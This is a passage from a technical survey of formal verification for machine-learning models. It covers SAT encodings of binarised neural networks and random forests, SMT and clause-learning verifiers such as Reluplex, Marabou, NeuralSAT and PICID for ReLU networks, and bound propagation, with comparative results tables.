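Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, changed the solver as well as the training. Encoding a neuron that fires when at least 50 of its 100 inputs agree with their weights takes almost 20,000 clauses with a two-way counter. Their solver, MiniSatCS, stores the neuron as a single constraint and keeps running counts of the inputs that agree and disagree. It sets the output to true once 50 agree, or to false once 51 disagree. If the output is already set to true and 50 inputs disagree, the remaining inputs must all agree. When a neuron causes a conflict, MiniSatCS generates an ordinary clause from the inputs responsible, so clause learning works as usual.

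This removes the problem of formula size. It does less about weak propagation, which Jia and Rinard dealt with through training.

Jia and Rinard's first change was to spread the zero weights more evenly across layers. The networks are convolutional, so their early layers slide small filters of weights across the image, and each weight in a filter appears in the constraints of hundreds of neurons. Rounding small weights to zero, as Narodytska's team had done, mostly removes weights from the later layers. In one small network, it set 81% of all weights to zero but only 16% of those in the first layer. Jia and Rinard instead trained a separate on/off switch for every weight, a method they call BinMask, which set 84% of weights to zero overall and at least 83% in every layer.

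The second change lowers the thresholds by adding a penalty to the training objective for every threshold above five. If a neuron's output depends on whether more than three of its inputs are true, a few assignments usually decide it, whereas a threshold of 150 requires many more.

The next table shows how each change affects the mean solving time over 40 test images, with a limit of one hour per image. CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Adversarial training means altering images during training to make the network misclassify them, then training it to classify them correctly.

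| Change | Network | Time before | Time after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting in the solver | Large, digits | 226 s | 0.66 s | 96.9% | Unchanged |
| Counting in the solver | Large, digits, adversarial training | 0.24 s | 0.005 s | 96.3% | Unchanged |
| BinMask | Small, digits | 756 s | 0.002 s | 97.6% | 97.4% |
| Low thresholds | Large, digits, adversarial training | 2,443 s | 0.005 s | 98.9% | 96.3% |
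| Low thresholds | Large, CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 206 s | 0.009 s | 53.9% | 35.2% |

In the solver rows, "before" means MiniSat with a clause encoding. In the other rows, "before" and "after" both use MiniSatCS. Some runs in the slow "before" cases hit the one-hour limit, including 65% of the runs for the large digit network without low thresholds, so the table understates the gains from training.

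The better solver made verification about 340 times faster on the harder digit network and about 50 times faster on the easier one, but it would not have made the large networks practical to verify without low thresholds. BinMask did not make them practical either. On the large digit network without adversarial training, the mean time was 2,522 seconds with rounded weights and 2,595 with BinMask. The bottleneck seems to differ between networks, and for the large ones it was the thresholds.

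The low thresholds reduced accuracy by 2.6 points on digits and by almost 19 points on CIFAR-10, to 35%, which is poor for a problem with ten classes. Besides the gain in speed, they made the CIFAR-10 network somewhat more robust, raising its accuracy under a standard gradient-based attack from 15% to 25%.

### Whole test sets in minutes

With all the changes combined, Jia and Rinard verified all 10,000 images in each of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets without a timeout. They compared the results with those of Kai Xiao and colleagues, who had trained real-valued networks with the same layers to be easy to verify, then verified them by mixed integer programming. The table covers the larger of two architectures. "Proven robust" is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. The radii are on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, so 0.3 is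 about 77 brightness levels.

| Data and radius | Weights | Mean time per image | Proven robust | Accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | Binarised | 0.11 s | 91.7% | 97.5% | 0 |
| Digits, 0.1 | Real-valued | 157 s | 95.6% | 99.0% | 0 |
| Digits, 0.3 | Binarised | 0.12 s | 77.6% | 96.4% | 0 |
| Digits, 0.3 | Real-valued | 204 s | 59.6% | 97.5% | 24.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Binarised | 0.18 s | 30.5% | 47.4% | 0 |
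| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Real-valued | 366 s | 41.4% | 61.4% | 9.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Binarised | 0.18 s | 22.6% | 35.0% | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Real-valued | 422 s | 19.8% | 42.8% | 5.4% |

Verifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set takes about half an hour at 0.18 seconds per image. For the largest radius, building the formula took 95% of that time and solving it took only 0.009 seconds per image, so the SAT search was no longer the bottleneck.

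The speed-ups of 338 to 2,441 times over real-valued networks, across both architectures, call for a little caution. Jia and Rinard took the real-valued figures from the earlier publication rather than rerunning the experiments on their own machine. Xiao's team had also tested its large networks on only the first 1,000 images. Neither point could explain a speed-up of several hundred times. But the comparison is old, and verifiers for real-valued networks have since become much faster.

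The large CIFAR-10 architecture has about 2.5 million weights, going by its layer sizes. In the version for the largest radius, 98% of the weights were zero, which leaves about 50,000 nonzero weights.

The digit networks also simplify their inputs, first rounding each pixel to a multiple of 0.61, which leaves three possible values. A pixel that may move by 0.3 in either direction covers a range of 0.6, slightly less than one rounding step, so it can take at most two of those values and adds at most one yes-or-no choice. The CIFAR-10 networks use a finer step of about 16 brightness levels, chosen on the same principle. The rounding is part of the network, so the proofs are valid for the original images. However, it would not work for a task that depends on fine differences in brightness.

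Exact verification also found counterexamples that attacks had missed. For the small digit network at radius 0.3, the gradient-based attack failed on 80.7% of test images, but the verifier proved only 66.4% of test images robust. The verifier never timed out, so the difference, 14.3% of test images, had counterexamples that the attack did not find.

### Binarised networks in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has made SAT verification of binarised networks faster and its results easier to check, but has not obviously extended it to larger networks. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) added the same kind of counting constraint to CryptoMiniSat, a more modern solver than MiniSat, and made it produce proofs that a separate program can check.

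They tested it on 960 robustness instances from *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019). Without proof output, the new solver solved every instance within 75 seconds. MiniSatCS, the solver from 2020, also solved all 960, taking at most 309 seconds on any of them. A twofold average speed-up on a benchmark the older solver could already complete is modest progress for five years.

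Most of those instances have counterexamples. The 125 that do not are a better test of how well a solver can prove properties. The next table gives their results with proof output switched on and a 500-second time limit.

| Solver | How it represents a neuron | Proven (of 125) | Proof confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaDiCaL | Clauses | 77 | 77 |
| RoundingSat | Linear inequalities over Boolean variables | 123 | 67 |
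| CryptoMiniSat-BNN | One counting constraint | 125 | 124 |

CaDiCaL is among the best general SAT solvers, so its 48 failures are unlikely to come from an outdated search method. On the instances it had in common with each, the new solver was on average 26 times faster than CaDiCaL and three times faster than RoundingSat. Translating everything into clauses is evidently the wrong choice for binarised networks, even with a current solver.

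The networks are small. Narodytska and colleagues (2020) write that one network in Baluta's study had about 50,000 parameters, and that their own was 3 to 10 times the size of those in earlier work. Yang and colleagues write that existing SAT-based methods apply only to "toy-sized" networks with hundreds of neurons and a few layers, which understates Jia and Rinard's results. Yang and colleagues' own evaluation still uses the 2019 benchmark, and they name binarised vision and language models as a future target.

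They made more progress on counting. A single counterexample gives little information about how common violations are, and nearly every trained network has some, so it can be more useful to estimate how many inputs within the radius break the property. An approximate model counter adds random constraints, each cutting the set of solutions roughly in half, until few enough remain to list. If n solutions remain after m halvings, the estimate is n · 2^m. The estimate has a chosen error margin and confidence level, so it is weaker than a proof. With a limit of 5,000 seconds, Yang and colleagues' counter produced a confirmed estimate for 827 of the 960 instances, compared with 41 for the clause-based version.

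In the worst case, verifying binarised networks is as hard as verifying ReLU networks. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a binarised network with two output classes ever outputs +1.

### The traffic-sign benchmark

The 2025 verification competition included a benchmark of binarised networks that classify traffic signs for autonomous driving, a task closer to practical use. Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan of the West University of Timișoara proposed it. Kaulen and colleagues report that the networks have 905,000 to 1.7 million parameters and 2,700 to 12,000 inputs, enough for colour images of roughly 30 by 30 to 64 by 64 pixels. The benchmark had 45 instances, each with a time limit of 480 seconds.

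Only one tool scored. It found counterexamples for 43 instances and proved nothing.

No SAT solver took part in this benchmark, so the results do not show that SAT-based verification fails on realistic binarised networks. Of the seven tools in the competition, only α,β-CROWN and PyRAT entered it, and both work mainly by computing bounds on each neuron's value. Bounds suit ReLU, whose output changes gradually with its input. The sign function's jump from −1 to +1 is harder for these tools, though not for SAT solvers, because a neuron whose sum may fall on either side of its threshold can output either value, however narrow the range of its sum.

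The score is also weak evidence of the ability to prove robustness. Forty-three of the properties were false, so no sound verifier could have proved them. At most two were true, and both remained unresolved. The results do show that these networks are fragile at the tested radii, and that a tool can detect this within eight minutes per instance.

The size of the traffic-sign networks does not determine whether a SAT solver could verify them. Jia and Rinard's large CIFAR-10 network nominally has more weights, but MiniSatCS took only a fraction of a second on it because training had removed nearly all of them. The traffic-sign networks are probably more like the dense networks that exhausted the memory in 2020, although a solver that supports counting constraints directly would not need to write them out as clauses. Running MiniSatCS or CryptoMiniSat-BNN on the same 45 instances would be a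 fair first test. A better benchmark would also need smaller radii or more robust networks, so that it contains properties worth proving.

### Networks with more than one bit

Networks that compute with several bits per value are more common in products than binarised networks, and harder for SAT solvers. Narodytska and colleagues (2017) noted that their method could in principle handle these networks, but expected it to scale even less well.

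Henzinger and colleagues simplified the bit-by-bit encoding in three ways (fixed values, fewer bits, shared computations). Together, these changes made verification up to a thousand times faster than earlier bit-exact methods, which were very slow.

Bit-level SAT may also not be the best exact method for quantised networks. In 2022 Yedi Zhang and colleagues presented QVIP, which expresses the network as integer linear constraints and keeps the rounding exact. They reported that it was about a hundred times faster than the best existing methods. By contrast, SAT beat integer programming on binarised networks in both of Narodytska's studies. The difference makes sense because an integer solver can represent an 8-bit sum as one linear expression, while a SAT solver needs hundreds of adders.

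FANNet, which Mahum Naseer and colleagues presented in 2020, uses model checking. A model checker takes a description of a system that moves from state to state and searches for a reachable state that violates a property, often using a SAT solver. FANNet describes the network as such a system and treats the noise on each input as a free choice, so a violation is a noise pattern that changes the classification. By collecting many such patterns, the team could also see which inputs were most sensitive and whether errors favoured one class. Their example network, which classifies leukaemia, tolerated input noise of up to 11%.

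The original FANNet network was extremely small. Naseer and colleagues published a successor in 2023 that merges states and divides the input range into segments. They claim that it runs up to 8,000 times faster than FANNet and handles networks with about 80 times as many parameters, including those of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. Kaulen and colleagues report that the ACAS Xu networks have 13,000 parameters, which implies about 160 for the original network. Even with this speed-up, model checking only reaches a benchmark that several other verifiers solve completely in minutes. FANNet is more useful for the range of questions it can help answer than for the size of the networks it can handle.

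### From a forest to a formula

Decision trees suit SAT much better than quantised networks do, because trees compare numbers with fixed thresholds and never multiply them. A random forest combines the votes of many trees, each trained on a random variation of the data.

To translate one, a program introduces a Boolean variable for every comparison that occurs in the forest. In a forest that decides on loans, a might stand for "age ≤ 40" and b for "income ≤ 30,000". If a tree votes to refuse whenever both are true, and v stands for "this tree votes to refuse", that path becomes the clause

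¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ v

Every path from a tree's root to a leaf gives one such clause. Comparisons on the same feature must also be consistent, since anyone aged 40 or under is also 50 or under. If d stands for "age ≤ 50", the clause ¬a ∨ d enforces this. A cardinality constraint counts the votes.

A forest of 100 trees, each with six levels of comparisons and two possible answers, takes under 23,000 clauses to encode, about the size of the easiest binarised network from 2020. Each tree has at most 64 leaves, so the paths take at most 6,400 clauses. The forest contains at most 6,300 comparisons, and keeping them consistent takes fewer clauses than that. With the sequential counter, "at most 50 of 100 trees vote to refuse" takes 9,949 clauses. The forest needs only this one count, while a binarised network needs one for every neuron.

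Robustness checking then works as it does for networks. Every comparison whose threshold lies outside the allowed range of its feature becomes a constant, and the solver searches over the rest. The translation involves no rounding, so any result for the formula also holds for the forest.

Researchers have used these formulas mainly to explain decisions. Suppose a forest refuses an applicant who has 20 recorded features. A sufficient explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee a refusal whatever the values of the others. To find a small one, a program starts with all 20 features fixed, frees one at a time and uses the solver to check whether the decision can now change. If it can't, the feature stays free. This takes 20 solver calls, and the resulting explanation holds for every possible value of the freed features, a far larger region than the small neighbourhood in a robustness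 property.

In *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (2021), Yacine Izza and Joao Marques-Silva used a SAT solver to explain the predictions of random forests. Their forests had 100 trees with depths between about three and eight, trained on a wide range of public datasets. Computing an explanation usually took seconds at most, although the problem is at least as hard as SAT in theory. They concluded that the method scales to forests of the size common in practice.

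Boosted trees are harder to encode in SAT than ensembles that count votes, because each leaf contributes a real number to a total score. In 2022 Alexey Ignatiev and colleagues attached these numbers to clauses as weights and used a MaxSAT solver, which looks for the assignment that satisfies clauses with the greatest total weight. They found this faster than an earlier SMT encoding.

Specialised algorithms compete with general solvers at verifying the robustness of tree ensembles. In 2019 Hongge Chen and colleagues showed that verifying a single tree takes only linear time, and that verifying an ensemble means finding leaves of different trees that the same input can reach. Their method gave bounds for boosted ensembles with hundreds of deep trees and ran hundreds of times faster than mixed integer programming. The bounds are sound but not always exact, which many users will accept in exchange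 for the speed.

### Whether these models are of application size

We can be fairly confident that SAT-based verification is tractable for shallow random forests of realistic size, more so than for the other models in this section. Many organisations use forests on tabular data for decisions about credit, fraud or medical risk, and scikit-learn, the most widely used Python library for such models, builds 100 trees by default.

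Scikit-learn averages the class probabilities from its trees, whereas the encoding above counts one vote per tree. The two can disagree on close cases, so a proof for a voting forest may not hold for an averaging one. Scikit-learn also sets no limit on depth by default. On a large dataset a tree may then grow to 10,000 leaves, and 100 such trees would need a million path clauses. SAT solvers can load formulas of that size without difficulty, but running times for trees of depth eight are a poor guide to how long these formulas would take to solve.

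It is harder to say whether binarised networks have been verified at realistic scale. They are used mainly on phones and embedded devices, where memory and power are scarce, so a network with 50,000 non-zero weights is not absurdly small. But the complete results are for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10 colour photographs, and the CIFAR-10 classifiers get at least half of their images wrong. A manufacturer could accept the restrictions on weights, thresholds and input precision if the resulting network were accurate enough. The digit classifiers are, at 96% to 97% accuracy, but the CIFAR-10 classifiers that MiniSatCS verified in milliseconds are too inaccurate to be worth deploying.

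## SAT search combined with arithmetic for ReLU networks

Most neural networks in use have real-valued weights, which a Boolean formula cannot represent directly. Encoding the arithmetic bit by bit produces large formulas even at low precision. One 8-bit neuron with 100 inputs takes around 57,000 clauses. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) avoids this by using a SAT solver for the yes-or-no choices and a second solver for the rest, which for ReLU networks is linear arithmetic.

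A ReLU neuron is either active or inactive, so one Boolean variable can represent its state. If it is active, its incoming value is at least 0 and its output equals that value. If it is inactive, its incoming value is at most 0 and its output is 0. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the remaining constraints are linear, and linear programming can check whether any input satisfies them while violating the property.

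The SAT solver guesses the case of one neuron, and the arithmetic solver checks whether the constraints so far still have a solution, with only loose limits on the undecided neurons. If there is no solution, no choice of cases for the undecided neurons can produce one, so the SAT solver backtracks as it would after any other conflict. If every neuron has a case and a solution remains, that solution is a counterexample.

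### Two neurons, four patterns

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ + h₂

The property to verify is y ≤ 1, which holds because y is the absolute value of x. But each neuron's output ranges from 0 to 1, so adding the separate bounds only gives y ≤ 2. A verifier using only these bounds has to split cases and check the negated property, y > 1, under each of the four activation patterns.

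| h₁ | h₂ | Possible x | y | Can y exceed 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | 0 to 1 | x | No |
| Inactive | Active | −1 to 0 | −x | No |
| Active | Active | 0 only | 0 | No |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 only | 0 | No |

Let a₁ stand for "h₁ is active" and a₂ for "h₂ is active". When both are true, the arithmetic solver has x ≥ 0 and −x ≥ 0, which leaves only x = 0. There y is 0, so y > 1 is impossible and the SAT solver can add the clause

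¬a₁ ∨ ¬a₂

This clause helps little with only two neurons, but in a network with 300 neurons, the same two-literal clause would rule out a quarter of all 2^300 patterns after a single conflict. In general, a clause with c literals in a network with n neurons rules out 2^(n−c) patterns.

A better solver needs only one guess here. If it guesses that h₁ is active, then x ≥ 0, so h₂ must output 0 and y = x, which is at most 1. This contradicts y > 1, so the solver learns ¬a₁. With h₁ inactive, x ≤ 0 and h₂ outputs −x, so y is again at most 1. This also contradicts y > 1, and the solver has no guess left to undo, so the property holds.

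### What general-purpose solvers could do

Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella were among the first to apply SMT solvers to neural networks, between 2010 and 2012. Their networks used the sigmoid activation, a smooth S-shaped curve, which they replaced with an approximation made of straight pieces. An existing SMT solver then searched for a counterexample. If the counterexample was an artefact of the approximation, they refined the approximation and tried again. The method worked for networks with at most 20 hidden neurons.

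ReLU is piecewise linear, so it needs no approximation, but general-purpose solvers did poorly on it too. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested four SMT solvers and the commercial linear programming solver Gurobi on two networks with 300 neurons each. They gave each solver eight simple questions of the form "can this output be at least c?", with a limit of four hours per question. The correct answer was always yes. CVC4 and Z3 solved none. Yices solved two, in 1 and 37 seconds, and MathSAT solved the same two in 34 minutes and 2.7 hours. Gurobi solved three within a second each but timed out whenever it had to split cases. The team's own solver, Reluplex, solved all eight in 2 to 93 seconds each.

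Newer general solvers have not closed this gap. In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) tried CVC5, the successor of CVC4, on the same family of networks. It did not answer any query within two hours.

### Reluplex: split only when necessary

Reluplex extends the simplex method for linear programming. Simplex starts from values that may violate some bounds and repairs the violations one at a time. Reluplex also lets a neuron's output temporarily differ from the ReLU of its input, and repairs the mismatch in the same way.

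Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on equations that match the two-neuron network above, with x between 0 and 1, and ask whether y can lie between 0.5 and 1. Every value starts at 0. Since y is too small, Reluplex raises it to 0.5. To keep y = h₁ + h₂, it raises h₁ to 0.5 as well. Now h₁ outputs 0.5 although its incoming value is 0, so Reluplex raises the incoming value to 0.5, and x with it. This lowers the incoming value of h₂ to −0.5, which agrees with its output of 0. Every constraint now holds, so x = 0.5 is a solution, and Reluplex found it without having to try the active and inactive cases of either neuron separately.

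In a larger network, a repair can break something else, and the same neuron may need repairing repeatedly. After five repairs, Reluplex splits the neuron into its two cases. Reluplex also tightens the limits on other neurons, which often shows that only one case is possible for them. After it had split about 10% of the neurons, the tighter limits often determined the case for all the rest.

Reluplex can undo several guesses at once when it reaches a contradiction. If the solver has made eight nested guesses and the contradiction stems from the fifth, it immediately discards guesses six to eight. This is part of what CDCL does, but Reluplex does not systematically use learned clauses to prevent the same conflict elsewhere in the search.

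### Ten days for the aircraft networks

The main test of Reluplex used the prototype of ACAS Xu, which has 45 networks of 300 neurons each. Each network takes inputs such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, and selects either "clear of conflict" or one of four kinds of turn. Together the networks take up less than 3 megabytes and could replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. The accompanying table gives Reluplex's original results, with mean times for the networks on which it reached an answer.

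| Property | Settled | Verdict | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: score for "clear" stays below a fixed limit if the intruder is distant and much slower | 41 of 45 networks | Holds | 2.7 hours |
| 2: in similar situations, "clear" is never the worst-rated advice | 36 of 36 | Holds for 1, fails for 35 | 38 minutes |
| 3: never "clear" with an intruder directly ahead | 42 of 42 | Holds | 11 minutes |
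| 4: a variant of property 3 | 42 of 42 | Holds | 5 minutes |
| 5: "strong right" if an intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 of 1 | Holds | 5.4 hours |
| 6: consistent advice in one input region | 1 of 1 | Holds | 50 hours |
| 7: no strong turn when the vertical separation is large | 0 of 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8: "clear" or "weak left" after "weak left", if the vertical separation is large | 1 of 1 | Fails | 11 hours |
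| 9: consistent advice in another region | 1 of 1 | Holds | 28 hours |
| 10: consistent advice in a third region | 1 of 1 | Holds | 5.5 hours |

The 166 verdicts took about ten days to compute. That is slow by current standards, but the original result was a large step because these networks had 15 times as many neurons as the largest in Pulina and Tacchella's work, and the properties covered whole flight situations rather than the areas around single inputs. The counterexample to property 8 confirmed a discrepancy with the lookup table that simulations had also revealed. The failures of property 2 were acceptable because the networks are designed to favour their previous advice.

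Reluplex can finish a search through 2^300 (about 10^90) patterns because it makes far fewer splits than there are patterns. For property 1, it made about 37,000 splits per network, and the maximum nesting depth averaged 47.

Proving local robustness took less time at small radii, but the time grew quickly with the radius. For one input, a proof took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01, 221 seconds at 0.025, 22 minutes at 0.05 and four hours at 0.1. A tenfold increase in the radius made the proof take about 2,400 times longer on the same network. Katz and colleagues also tried to prove robustness for all inputs at once by comparing two copies of the network on slightly different inputs. This doubles the number of neurons and removes the small input region that keeps most of them stable. The method worked only for small networks.

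### Marabou and the limit of about a thousand neurons

Katz's group first presented Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, in 2019. Marabou still combines case splitting with a simplex solver, but it computes tighter bounds on the neurons' values beforehand and can divide a query into parts that run on separate processor cores. For networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, it also divides the input region.

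Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, ran Marabou on a 64-core machine with a limit of 15 minutes per instance. The 2021 version settled 184 of 186 ACAS Xu instances. It settled 55 of 90 instances on fully connected digit classifiers with about 500 to 1,500 neurons, and produced only errors on convolutional classifiers for colour photographs with 17,000 neurons or more. The 2022 version settled 42 fewer ACAS Xu instances than the 2021 version.

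### NeuralSAT: learning clauses about neurons

Duong's team designed the verifier NeuralSAT around clause learning, which Reluplex and Marabou had largely left out. NeuralSAT's arithmetic solver combines linear programming with fast, approximate bounds on every neuron's value, which it can compute on a graphics processor.

The paper's own example shows how these parts work together. The inputs are u, between −1 and 1, and v, between −2 and 2, and the network computes

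p = ReLU(−0.5u + 0.5v + 1), q = ReLU(u + v − 1), z = −p + q − 1

The property to verify is z ≤ 0. Initially, the solver knows only that q ≤ 2 and p ≥ 0, so z could be as high as 1 and the solver has to split. It guesses that q is inactive. Then z is at most −1, which rules out a violation, and the solver learns the clause "q is active". For q to be active, u + v must exceed 1. This makes the input to p greater than 0.5, so p must also be active, and the solver doesn't need to guess. The network is now a linear function, z = 1.5u + 0.5v − 3, whose maximum is −0.5, so a violation is impossible in this last case too.

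After each guess, NeuralSAT checks every undecided neuron and sets those with only one possible case. SMT solvers usually avoid such thorough checking because it is slow, but here it added only about 4% to the running time on average.

NeuralSAT also restarts the search after 300 cases or 50 seconds. It discards its guesses but keeps its learned clauses, so it can try the neurons in a different order without repeating known mistakes. Before the search starts, it runs two quick attacks that look for a counterexample directly.

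Duong and colleagues compared it with several other verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, which did not learn clauses at the time. The table shows how many instances each tool settled.

| Benchmark | Neurons per network | Instances | Marabou (2021) | NeuralSAT | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 186 | 184 | 184 | 185 |
| Digits | 500–1,500 | 90 | 55 | 57 | 78 |
| Photographs (CIFAR2020) | 17,000–62,000 | 203 | 0 | 187 | 190 |
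| Photographs (residual networks) | 11,000 | 144 | No result | 61 | 72 |
| Photographs (hard instances) | 9,000–49,000 | 60 | No result | 58 | 60 |

The time limit was 30 minutes for the hard instances and 15 minutes for the others. The team created the hard set by removing instances that α,β-CROWN and another tool, MN-BaB, could solve within 20 seconds.

NeuralSAT handled networks about 40 times as large as the largest that Marabou could settle. Duong and colleagues see this as evidence that clause learning helps. The last column suggests that the advantage comes instead from fast bound computation on a graphics processor, which NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN have and Marabou lacks. α,β-CROWN did at least as well as NeuralSAT on every benchmark without learning any clauses.

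The team also points to the number of patterns that learned clauses exclude. In the largest network, with 62,464 neurons, the average clause had 16 literals and therefore excluded 2^62,448 patterns, which is only one in every 65,536. Most of the excluded patterns were probably impossible anyway, because many neurons are stable and the others depend on the same inputs.

The ablation, an experiment that switches off one part of a system to measure its effect, also leaves open whether clause learning helps. On the 60 hard instances, NeuralSAT proved 38 properties without restarts and 58 with them. Clause learning was on in both runs, so the result shows only that restarts help a solver that learns clauses. It would also support clause learning if restarts were useless without learned clauses. Duong's team expects this, reasoning that a restart without them just reruns the search in a different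 order, but did not test it. But a different order can help a lot when the first guesses were bad. The median number of guesses fell by only 9%, which is hard to reconcile with learned clauses cutting away huge parts of the search.

Clause learning also takes time, so *DeepCDCL* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) runs it asynchronously to delay the search less. The paper reports a significant speed-up "in most cases" on ACAS Xu and MNIST networks, which are again fairly small.

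### Clauses from proofs of unsatisfiability

A short clause excludes more patterns than a long one. If the solver has made 40 guesses when it hits a conflict, it can always learn the clause "not all of these 40 together", but that excludes little beyond the case it has just checked. To learn a shorter clause, the solver has to identify which guesses caused the conflict. Earlier verifiers often did this by solving the linear program again with some guesses removed, which is slow.

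PICID, the verifier from Isac and colleagues, uses the proof that the linear program has no solution to identify which guesses made it unsolvable. The proof is a list of multipliers, one for each equation. Multiplying each equation by its multiplier and adding the results gives an expression that should equal 0 but cannot, given the limits on its variables.

The two-neuron network shows how this works. Suppose the solver has guessed that h₁ is active, so h₁ = x. Subtracting this from the equation for the output gives

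x + h₂ − y = 0

But x is at most 1, h₂ is 0, and y is greater than 1, so the left side is negative. The limit on x comes from the property's input range, and the limit on y comes from the property's negation. The value h₂ = 0 follows from x ≥ 0, which follows from the guess about h₁. These facts depend on only that one guess, so the solver learns the one-literal clause ¬a₁. It would learn the same clause if it had first made 39 other guesses about unrelated neurons.

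The first version of the work, from March 2025, shortens clauses further by deleting half of the literals and checking whether the old multipliers still give a contradiction. This check takes much less computation than solving a new linear program. It can miss a possible deletion, but the clause remains correct.

PICID connects two existing programs, Marabou for the arithmetic and CaDiCaL for the SAT search, through a standard interface called IPASIR-UP. CaDiCaL notifies Marabou whenever it sets a variable, makes a guess or backtracks. On request, Marabou returns consequences, the clause that justifies each one, and a conflict clause when the constraints have no solution. Because the two programs remain separate, a verifier could benefit from improvements in SAT solvers without being rebuilt.

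The most useful evidence on clause learning comes from comparing PICID with Marabou when both write proofs in the same format. The next table gives results without parallel processing, with time limits of 90 minutes for ACAS Xu and digits and 30 minutes for the other two benchmarks. The speed-up covers the true properties that every tested configuration settled.

| Benchmark | Neurons | Queries | Reported proven, Marabou → PICID | Counterexamples, Marabou → PICID | Speed-up for proofs |
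|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 180 | 82 → 95 | 40 → 42 | 2.3× |
| Cersyve (control) | 64–198 | 20 | 7 → 8 | 10 → 10 | 2.7× |
| SafeNLP (text) | 128 | 1,080 | 202 → 246 | 578 → 620 | 5.0× |
| Digits | 512–1,024 | 540 | 165 → 209 | 36 → 25 | 4.6× |

PICID proved more on all four benchmarks, although an independent checker rejected two of its eight Cersyve proofs. PICID's results on counterexamples were mixed, and it found fewer on digits. That makes sense, since learned clauses help exclude cases, while a search can reach a counterexample by luck without excluding many.

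PICID also replaced Marabou's search with CaDiCaL and changed how it picks the next neuron, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of clause learning. The March 2025 version made a cleaner comparison between proof-based clauses, trivial clauses and none, and reported a two- to threefold improvement over a similar approach. Clause learning therefore probably helps this kind of verifier by a factor of two to five on proofs, but not enough to match tools that rely on fast bounds. Even with 16 cores, PICID settled 155 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries, while NeuralSAT settled all of them.

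The March 2025 version beat optimised verifiers on some queries about activation patterns, which define the input region by which neurons are on or off instead of by distance from an image. In one group, where every query had a counterexample, it found 612, compared with 408 for Marabou and 156 for NeuralSAT. NeuralSAT found the most counterexamples in two other groups, but with its preliminary attack switched off, it found none in any of the three. In the last group, where every settled property was true, the new solver and Marabou each proved 1,020 and NeuralSAT proved 1,018, but the new solver took 430 seconds on average and Marabou took 10. The new solver's advantage in one group out of four is a narrow basis for claiming that it outperforms the state of the art.

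### Verifying the code instead of the network

All these tools verify a mathematical description of the network, but a manufacturer runs a program, often written in C, that may contain an indexing error or round its results differently. General software verifiers can analyse the program itself by translating its statements into formulas for a SAT or SMT solver.

They reach their limit on much smaller networks. In 2025 Edoardo Manino, who also proposed the SAT ReLU benchmark, and colleagues tested eight such verifiers on 912 tasks written in plain C, from single activation functions to whole networks. On average, the tools solved about 11% of the tasks correctly and gave a wrong verdict on about 3%. Networks with 64 to 512 neurons were at the upper limit of what the tools could handle.

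Much of the difficulty comes from the arithmetic. A linear programming solver treats a neuron's weighted sum as one equation, whereas an exact analysis of the code has to model every multiplication and addition, including the rounding after each. Standard single-precision numbers have 24 significant bits, and multiplying two 24-bit numbers with the textbook circuit takes about 9,300 clauses, compared with 920 for two 8-bit numbers. An ACAS Xu network has 13,000 weights, so its multiplications alone could need 120 million clauses. Treating the weights as constants would reduce that number, but the additions and rounding would increase it.

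Rounding also invalidates the algebra that makes linear programming efficient. In single precision, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the sum is rounded back to 100,000,000, whereas (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. PICID reorders and cancels terms when it adds up equations to find a contradiction, but a code-level verifier cannot do this freely.

A general verifier also has to recover the network from code made up of loops, array accesses and "if" statements. It has no built-in way to identify a loop as a layer or an "if" as a ReLU, and it may unroll the loops into thousands of separate operations before analysing them. A specialised verifier receives the layers and weights directly, so it can compute bounds for a whole layer at once.

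## Bound propagation and branch and bound

α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the yearly verification competition every year from 2021 to 2025, does not start by guessing which neurons are active. It first computes a limit on the network's output that holds for every allowed input. If that limit proves the property, the work is done. If not, it splits the problem into cases and computes a tighter limit for each. Researchers call the first step bound propagation and the combination with case splitting branch and bound.

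### From intervals to lines

For the two-neuron network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, interval bounds give only y ≤ 2, although y ≤ 1 holds. They do not capture that the first neuron's output is large only when x is near 1, and the second's only when x is near −1.

A linear bound keeps x in the formula. Between −1 and 1, the ReLU curve never rises above the straight line that joins its two endpoints, so

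ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2

ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

The x terms cancel, so the right-hand sides add up to 1. This proves the property without a split, whereas SAT-style search needed one guess.

For a general neuron, let the incoming value z lie between l and u. A stable neuron's output is already a straight line, so it adds no error. For an unstable neuron, where l is negative and u positive, the verifier encloses the output between two lines:

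αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

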